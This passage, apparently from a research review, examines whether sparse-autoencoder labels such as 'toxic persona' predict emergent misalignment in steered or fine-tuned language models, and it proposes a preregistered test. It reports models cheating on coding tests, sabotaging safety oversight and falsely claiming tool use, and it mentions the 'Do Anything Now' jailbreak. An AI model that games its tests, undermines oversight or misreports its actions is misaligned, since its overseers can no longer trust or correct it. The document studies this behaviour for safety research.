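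Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on harmless but unusual data. The share of coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.88% after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet-related themes. A toxic persona is therefore not necessary to explain a small rise in misalignment. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing simpler explanations and measuring general ability as well as coherence, since steering can damage a model in ways that a coherence score misses.

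Vetter and colleagues reply by citing the other group's human check described earlier, in which the grader agreed with the two annotators 91% and 93% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned. This is a good response to the worry that the grader is unreliable, but it is less convincing for steered answers, because the other group studied models misaligned by examples in the prompt, and steered text can be stranger. Gupta and colleagues also warn that high agreement can hide deeper faults. They found that 18% of the scenarios in a deception benchmark with a reported 97.1% human agreement lacked the facts needed to judge the answer.

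Gupta and colleagues anticipate two other objections that apply to persona names: words like "deception" are useful shorthand, and researchers doing exploratory work need freedom to suggest ideas before they can prove them. They accept both points but ask researchers to define such words and to say clearly when a finding is exploratory. By that standard, "toxic persona" is acceptable as a hypothesis.

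*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a more informative benchmark, which scores eight kinds of behaviour separately, as changes from the original model, and uses several graders with human checks. Models with similar overall misalignment rates behaved quite differently. The same approach would suit steering, because rival labels often imply the same overall rate but a different mixture of behaviours. For instance, if "toxic persona" is the right label, steering should increase threats and illegal advice across many subjects, while if "violent content" is right, it should increase descriptions of violence even without intent to harm. Researchers would need to write down these predictions before steering, since almost any mixture of bad behaviour can be made to fit a persona afterwards.

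## Whether a label predicts more than the activation data

In theory, a label written from activation data contains nothing that the data lack, but it can still help in practice because no person or language model can make full use of millions of activations. The most direct evidence comes from Vetter and colleagues, who found that steering with latents chosen by label caused much more misalignment than steering with latents drawn at random. This supports using labels to find latents related to harm, but it doesn't show that the word "persona" improves predictions.

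### Why an ideal predictor gains nothing

Suppose someone wants to predict Y, for instance whether steering with a latent will make a model recommend crimes. Let A be the activation data, meaning a set of passages with the latent's activation on every token. Let L be the label that an explainer wrote after reading A. The label's added value is the conditional mutual information, which is how much L reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has A:

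$$I(Y; L \mid A) = H(Y \mid A) - H(Y \mid A, L)$$

H is the entropy of Y, or the remaining uncertainty in bits. The added value is zero for the following reasons:

1. The explainer worked only from A, so L = f(A) for some function f.
2. Anyone who has A and knows f can work out L, so having both A and L is the same as having A.
3. Therefore H(Y | A, L) = H(Y | A), and the difference is zero.

Language models choose their words partly at random, but the result still holds as long as the randomness has no connection with Y.

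A label may predict more than the activation data if the labeller also used other evidence. Dupré la Tour and Mossing named their "provocative" latent partly from answers the model gave while the latent was being steered, so the name contains information about behaviour that activations on text may lack. A fair comparison would give the same steered answers to the predictor who has no label. The same applies to Wang and colleagues' names if the labellers knew the steering results.

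### What a limited predictor can gain

The ideal predictor knows exactly how every pattern of activation relates to behaviour. Real predictors don't, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain why this matters. An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text is any use to a reader who can't break the code. They define usable information as

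$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here 𝒱 is the set of prediction rules the predictor can use. The first term is the average error of the best rule without X, and the second is the average error of the best rule with X, both in bits. Processing the data can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies this idea to features computed from a dataset, which create no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

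As a toy example, suppose latents have four equally common patterns of activation:

| Pattern | Chance of threats under steering | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | toxic |
| 2 | 70% | toxic |
| 3 | 10% | harmless |
| 4 | 10% | harmless |

A predictor who can't tell the patterns apart must predict 45% for every latent, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty. With the label, they can predict 80% or 10%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.60 bits. An ideal predictor, who recognises all four patterns, has 0.57 bits left with or without the label. The label therefore gives the first predictor nearly all the predictive information in the data, leaving out only the difference between patterns 1 and 2.

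A label can also add the explainer's knowledge of the world to the activation data. An explainer that recognises the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak can name it, and a reader who knows what such prompts do can then guess how the model will behave, which a table of activations would not suggest to that reader. But a wrong label can mislead. A reader who sees "toxic persona" may expect a stable character with goals when the latent only tracks abusive language.

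Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use labels to generate hypotheses about what predicts an outcome. They train an autoencoder on representations of texts such as headlines, select latents that predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe each one. They also prove a "triangle inequality" showing that if a latent predicts the outcome, a sufficiently faithful description of it does too. A label can therefore predict the outcome just because the latent does, so its success alone doesn't show that it adds predictive power. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. On that view, a persona label is most useful when it suggests a new test.

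Any claim that a label helps prediction therefore needs a stated baseline. Chance is a weak baseline, since some predictors that use no label beat it. For example, *Look Before You Steer* found that latents with closer neighbours tended to need less steering strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of −0.546 with the strength needed to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The correlations were weaker in Llama, and geometry predicted only how the latents ranked by required strength, not the strength itself. Still, anyone who claims that a label predicts how easily a latent steers should first check how well the latent's direction predicts it.

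### Detecting misaligned models by number

Most of the predictive results for GPT-4o's latent #10, labeled "toxic persona", would be the same if nobody had named it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data and recorded the latent's average activation. It rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment rate was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The rise in activation is a useful early warning, but an engineer could have detected it just as early without the label.

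The same is true of several other results:

- The latent's average activation on a single evaluation prompt was enough to classify a model accurately as aligned or misaligned. Prompts designed to bring out misalignment worked better than ordinary instructions.
- The latent rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.
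- It was not very active in models fine-tuned on text written by people. Some of those models gave misaligned answers, but they were also fairly incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think that the cause was different.
- The effect of steering with the latent on how well GPT-4o predicts a dataset distinguished wrong advice from correct advice with an average precision of about 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

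The results for cheating and for mixed data are the most convincing because Wang and colleagues did not use the cheating model or the mixtures to rank the latents. They ranked the latents by how much each one's activation rose in nine misaligned models, so it is less surprising that one of the chosen latents separated those models from aligned ones.

Labels could help more when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that bring out misalignment. The "toxic persona" latent came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three "sarcastic persona" latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading the top hundred labels would have seen all four and might have decided to test the model for toxic behaviour, an idea they could not have got from a list of numbers. This is probably the best case for labels in the paper. But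 the researchers already knew which latents mattered, and the paper doesn't report how many other labels near the top were equally alarming. If a harmless fine-tuning run also produced twenty sinister labels, reading the list would mostly waste time.

### Predicting the kind of misbehaviour

A label is more likely to add information when the goal is to predict which kind of misbehaviour will appear. Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on a broader set of prompts and compared the results with the latents that had become most active. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had high activation in "sarcasm/satire" (#31) and "sarcasm in fiction" (#55), and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had high activation in "understatement" (#249) instead. This label fits well because subtly bad advice often plays down a danger.

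The steering effects described earlier, such as illegal recommendations from "toxic persona", also fit the names fairly well.

Wang and colleagues describe the activation patterns as "in some ways predictive" of behaviour, but the paper reports no prediction recorded before measuring the behaviour. Recording predictions first matters because persona labels are easy to fit to results afterwards. If steering with the "toxic persona" latent had produced factual errors and not illegal advice, a reader could have explained that a malicious character lies. The label does not rule out lying, so it did not predict the finding that steering caused no extra factual errors.

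The result for absurd answers is also weaker evidence for the names than it first appears. Someone with only the list of names would probably have picked "sarcasm/satire" as the latent most closely tied to satirical answers, but "sarcasm in fiction" (#55) had the stronger effect. Wang and colleagues focused on #55 because they had already seen its effect on such answers in steering experiments. Picking the latent that steers this behaviour most, without considering names, leads to the same choice. The comparison between models also used only one training run per dataset, and no model's overall pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

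The search in the cheating model gave similarly mixed results. The "deception" latent had the second-largest effect on whether the model pretends to have used tools it lacks, though its name suggests it would have the largest. A latent for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on sabotage of safety oversight, which few people would have guessed from its name. So the names gave a rough idea of the behaviour, but steering was needed to find out the details.

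### Latents chosen by label and at random

Vetter and colleagues came closest to a direct test in August 2026, when they compared the latents they had selected by reading explanations with the random latents mentioned earlier. Both groups came from the 200 latents that had risen most in each domain of fine-tuning (medical, legal and security). These are the averages of each latent's highest misalignment rate with at most 10% of answers incoherent:

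| Model | Chosen by label | Random | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% | 3.08 |

The overall difference was 3.27 points, with a 95% range of 1.97 to 4.70. This is exactly the average of the three rows, so it evidently leaves out Gemma 3 27B, the model with the strongest single latent. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Vetter and colleagues randomly reassigned the latents to the "chosen" and "random" groups within each model. Fewer than one in a thousand reassignments produced a gap this large.

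Only 25 (20%) of the 126 latents that the researchers selected across all four models caused coherent misalignment. In Gemma 2, three of the 39 selected latents account for more than half of the average. Random latents had a far smaller effect. Their average of 0.06% means that no random latent in Gemma 2 or Llama can have had a rate much above 3%. Choosing by label therefore greatly improved the odds of finding a latent that causes coherent misalignment, even though most of the selected latents did not cause it.

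Vetter and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activation rose in fine-tuning and found no correlation between a latent's rank and its effect under steering. In Gemma 2, "Sarcastic Praise" was among the top five in every domain and reached a misalignment rate of 10.42%. "Megalomaniacal Declarations" ranked 174th, 74th and 330th and reached 35.88%. The rise in activation was still useful as a filter, since the researchers had already used it to discard nearly all of each model's latents, but exact rank was a poor guide to the effects of those that remained.

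### Other reasons for the gap

The two groups differed in more than their labels. Vetter and colleagues chose the latents by hand, so the result reflects their expert judgement as well as the labels. They also favoured latents that had risen in several domains, which they could identify from activation data alone. This preference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because some successful latents had not risen in several domains. For example, "Infidelity Advice Detector" fell after legal fine-tuning and ranked 666th after medical fine-tuning.

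They also tried additional strengths on promising latents, which can only raise a latent's best score. Smaller steps between strengths help especially when misalignment and incoherence rise together, because the experimenter can stop just short of the 10% limit on incoherent answers. Nine of the 25 successful latents had their best result with between 9% and 10% of answers incoherent, so the additional strengths may have helped some of the weaker successes. But they are unlikely to explain the result for "Collective Mobilization Rhetoric", which reached 31.25% with only 3.75% of answers incoherent.

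The random baseline is a bigger concern. Most of the latents that rose concerned the structure of conversations and prompts, or specific tokens, so the comparison was largely between latents with sinister explanations and latents for things like formatting. Labels could beat this baseline just by distinguishing harmful text from features like punctuation. A program that scored the toxicity of the passages that most strongly activated each latent, without writing any label, might have chosen latents about as well.

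The titles of the successful latents also give little support to "persona" in particular. Only three of the 25 name a persona or a type of person: "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", "Roleplay Persona Detector" and "Machiavellian Strategist". Many of the others describe harmful content or a manner of speaking, such as "Lethal Force Advocacy", "Abusive Control Language" and "Clandestine Operation Framing". "Emphatic Discourse Framing" doesn't sound harmful, yet it reached 15%.

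Six of the 25 longer explanations contain the word "persona". The median misalignment rate is 13.1% for those six latents and 12.1% for the other 19, so by this rough check the word barely predicts how strongly a successful latent steers. It might still predict which latents succeed, but checking that would require the names of the 101 latents that failed, and Vetter and colleagues list only the successes.

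Labels can also be compared with stronger baselines than a random draw. Dupré la Tour and Mossing compared the 100 latents whose activation rose most with the 100 that scored highest on attribution, their estimate of how much each latent contributes to bad answers. They tested broad misalignment, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers, and undesirable validation, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour when steered, and the average effect was larger. Attribution needs examples of the bad behaviour but no labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that picking latents only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. It suggests including latents with related directions, which doesn't require labels either.

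The result may also depend on the outcome measured. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares selected latents with random active ones on multiple-choice questions. At two positions in the prompt, steering with the selected latents changed the model's preference between answers more than steering with the random ones, and corrected slightly more wrong answers. The selected latents had no clear advantage in turning right answers into wrong ones, and at another position the random latents had the larger effect. Vetter and colleagues' comparison covers only the misalignment rate, so it is still unknown whether labels also help to find latents that cause flattery or factual errors.

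### Fine-tuning on the text that activates a latent

For 23 of the successful latents, Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those with the highest average activation. When they fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for a latent, that latent's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases. The documents for "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" featured villains most clearly, which supports the name.

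They tested whether such documents could cause misalignment for three latents: "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" in Gemma 3, "Collective Mobilization Rhetoric" in Gemma 2 and "Abusive Control Language" in Llama. Lightly cleaned versions of the documents, paired with suitable questions, did not cause it. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment to as much as 10.42% in Gemma 3, where just under 10% of answers were incoherent.

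The control repeated the procedure with random web documents. At the same learning rate, Gemma 3 reached only 3.96%. Pooled across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the latent's documents as with random ones (95% range 1.53 to 3.51). The evidence is weaker than this range suggests because, as the paper acknowledges, each set of answers comes from a single fine-tuned model and only eight questions. Only one of the four comparisons was significant on its own.

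The control also doesn't isolate the latent's effect. For each latent, the researchers had language models score 50,000 documents for quality and for misaligned content, then kept the 1,000 best pairs. For the control, they drew 1,100 random documents and used all of them for training and evaluation, so they can't have filtered those for misaligned content. The filter could therefore explain the difference. A better control would use the 1,000 most harmful of 50,000 random documents, because it would show whether the latent helps find anything that an ordinary search for harmful text would miss.

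Another comparison in the same experiment bears more directly on names. Vetter and colleagues also trained each Gemma model on the pairs derived from the other model's latent. These are the misalignment rates at the middle learning rate, where all four models stayed coherent:

| Source of the documents | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 10.83% | 7.08% |
| Collective Mobilization Rhetoric | 7.08% | 3.30% |

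In both models, the documents for the "harmful persona" caused more misalignment, which someone who had seen only the two names would probably have guessed. But one could have guessed the same from the steering results, where the two latents had reached 62% and 31%. Each figure was based on about 240 answers, so the differences could also be due to chance.

### Judging latents without labels

Paulo and Belrose show that people can recognise a latent's pattern without anyone putting it into words. In their intruder test, a judge sees five 32-token passages, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 latents from a small language model, the researchers were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four active passages came from the strongest tenth of the latent's activity. Claude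 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83.

Their second method replaces the judge with an embedding model. It takes a new passage q that activates the latent and checks whether q is closer to other active passages than to inactive ones:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i} \cos(q, e_i^{+}) - \sum_{i} \cos(q, e_i^{-})\right)$$

The e⁺ are active passages and the e⁻ are inactive ones, and there are N of each. If the active passages share a recognisable meaning, Δ should be positive. The method repeats this calculation with inactive passages in place of q and combines the results into a score for the latent.

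The embedding method's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results on the intruder test, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing, which needs a label, and 0.48 for detection. Labels therefore seem unnecessary for deciding whether a latent has a clear pattern. However, the embedding method depends on labels indirectly, because the researchers trained the embedding model on about 300 latents whose labels had scored well. Without that training, the correlation fell to 0.42.

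In the intruder test, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one out 51% of the time even when all five passages activated the latent, four from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. Strong and weak activations often go with different kinds of text, and a single short label leaves out that difference.

Neither method can replace a name when people disagree about what the pattern is. A latent for violence and a latent for villains could both get perfect scores, since any judge can tell a villain's threats from a recipe. The work does provide a much tougher baseline for labels. A forecaster could read twenty active passages without the label and predict whether the latent will be active on a new passage, or what steering with the latent will do. If adding the label doesn't improve the predictions, the label is only a convenient shorthand for the passages. No published study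 appears to have tried this with persona latents.

### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would start with names that nobody can adjust later. Labellers would describe several hundred latents from text alone, without knowing which had risen after fine-tuning or what steering with them did. They would publish the names before anyone ran the steering. Forecasters, either people or language models, would then predict how often steering with each latent produces threats, illegal advice, factual errors, flattery and absurd answers. Different forecasters would get different information:

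| Information given | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Example passages and activation data only | how well people predict without a name |
| The same, plus the latent's real name | whether the name adds anything |
| The same, plus the name of another harmful latent | whether the specific name matters |
| The same, plus only "harmful content" or "other content" | whether a crude warning does as well |

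The swapped names should come from other harmful latents. If "toxic persona" were swapped with a name like "line breaks", the real name would predict much better, but only because it shows that the text is harmful. The experimenters should also fix the steering strengths in advance, since *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a latent labelled as AI self-disclaimers whose steered answers changed form at higher strengths.

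Each forecast would be a probability, which makes it possible to measure the name's value in bits:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{q_{\text{name}}(y_i)}{q_{\text{base}}(y_i)}$$

Here y is the outcome in case i, and each q is the probability that a forecaster gave to that outcome, with or without the name. Suppose a forecaster says 50% without the name and 80% with it. The name then scores +0.68 bits if the behaviour appears and −1.32 bits if it doesn't. The behaviour would have to appear in about two out of three such cases for the name's average score to reach zero, so vivid names that make people overconfident score worse.

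Predictors that don't use the labels should be tested on the same cases. These would include the rise in activation, attribution, the geometry of the directions, and a toxicity score for the passages that activate each latent most strongly. If the labels predict better than a random draw but no better than these alternatives, the test would repeat Vetter and colleagues' result without explaining it.

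The second half of the experiment would use new models fine-tuned on data not used to choose the latents, such as bad tax advice or faulty laboratory instructions. Forecasters would see which labelled latents had become more active and predict how each model misbehaves. Their predictions would be compared mainly with those of a statistical model that had learned from earlier fine-tuning runs which latents, identified only by number, go with which behaviours. Labels should help most when there are only a few earlier runs to learn from. After hundreds of runs, the statistical model might predict just as well without them.

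The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. If 20% of latents chosen by their full names cause misalignment, compared with 10% of those chosen by a "harmful content" score, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 latents in each group. Vetter and colleagues needed 40 to 90 minutes to steer a small model with one latent at one strength. At that rate, testing 400 latents at five strengths each would take between 1,300 and 3,000 hours of computing, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

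Another group of forecasters could test whether the word "persona" matters. They would see every label with that word replaced, so that "toxic persona" became "toxic content". If a latent represents a character, its traits should appear together, even across subjects unrelated to violence. If forecasters predict those traits better with "toxic persona" than with "toxic content", the word adds information that they could not extract from the data themselves.
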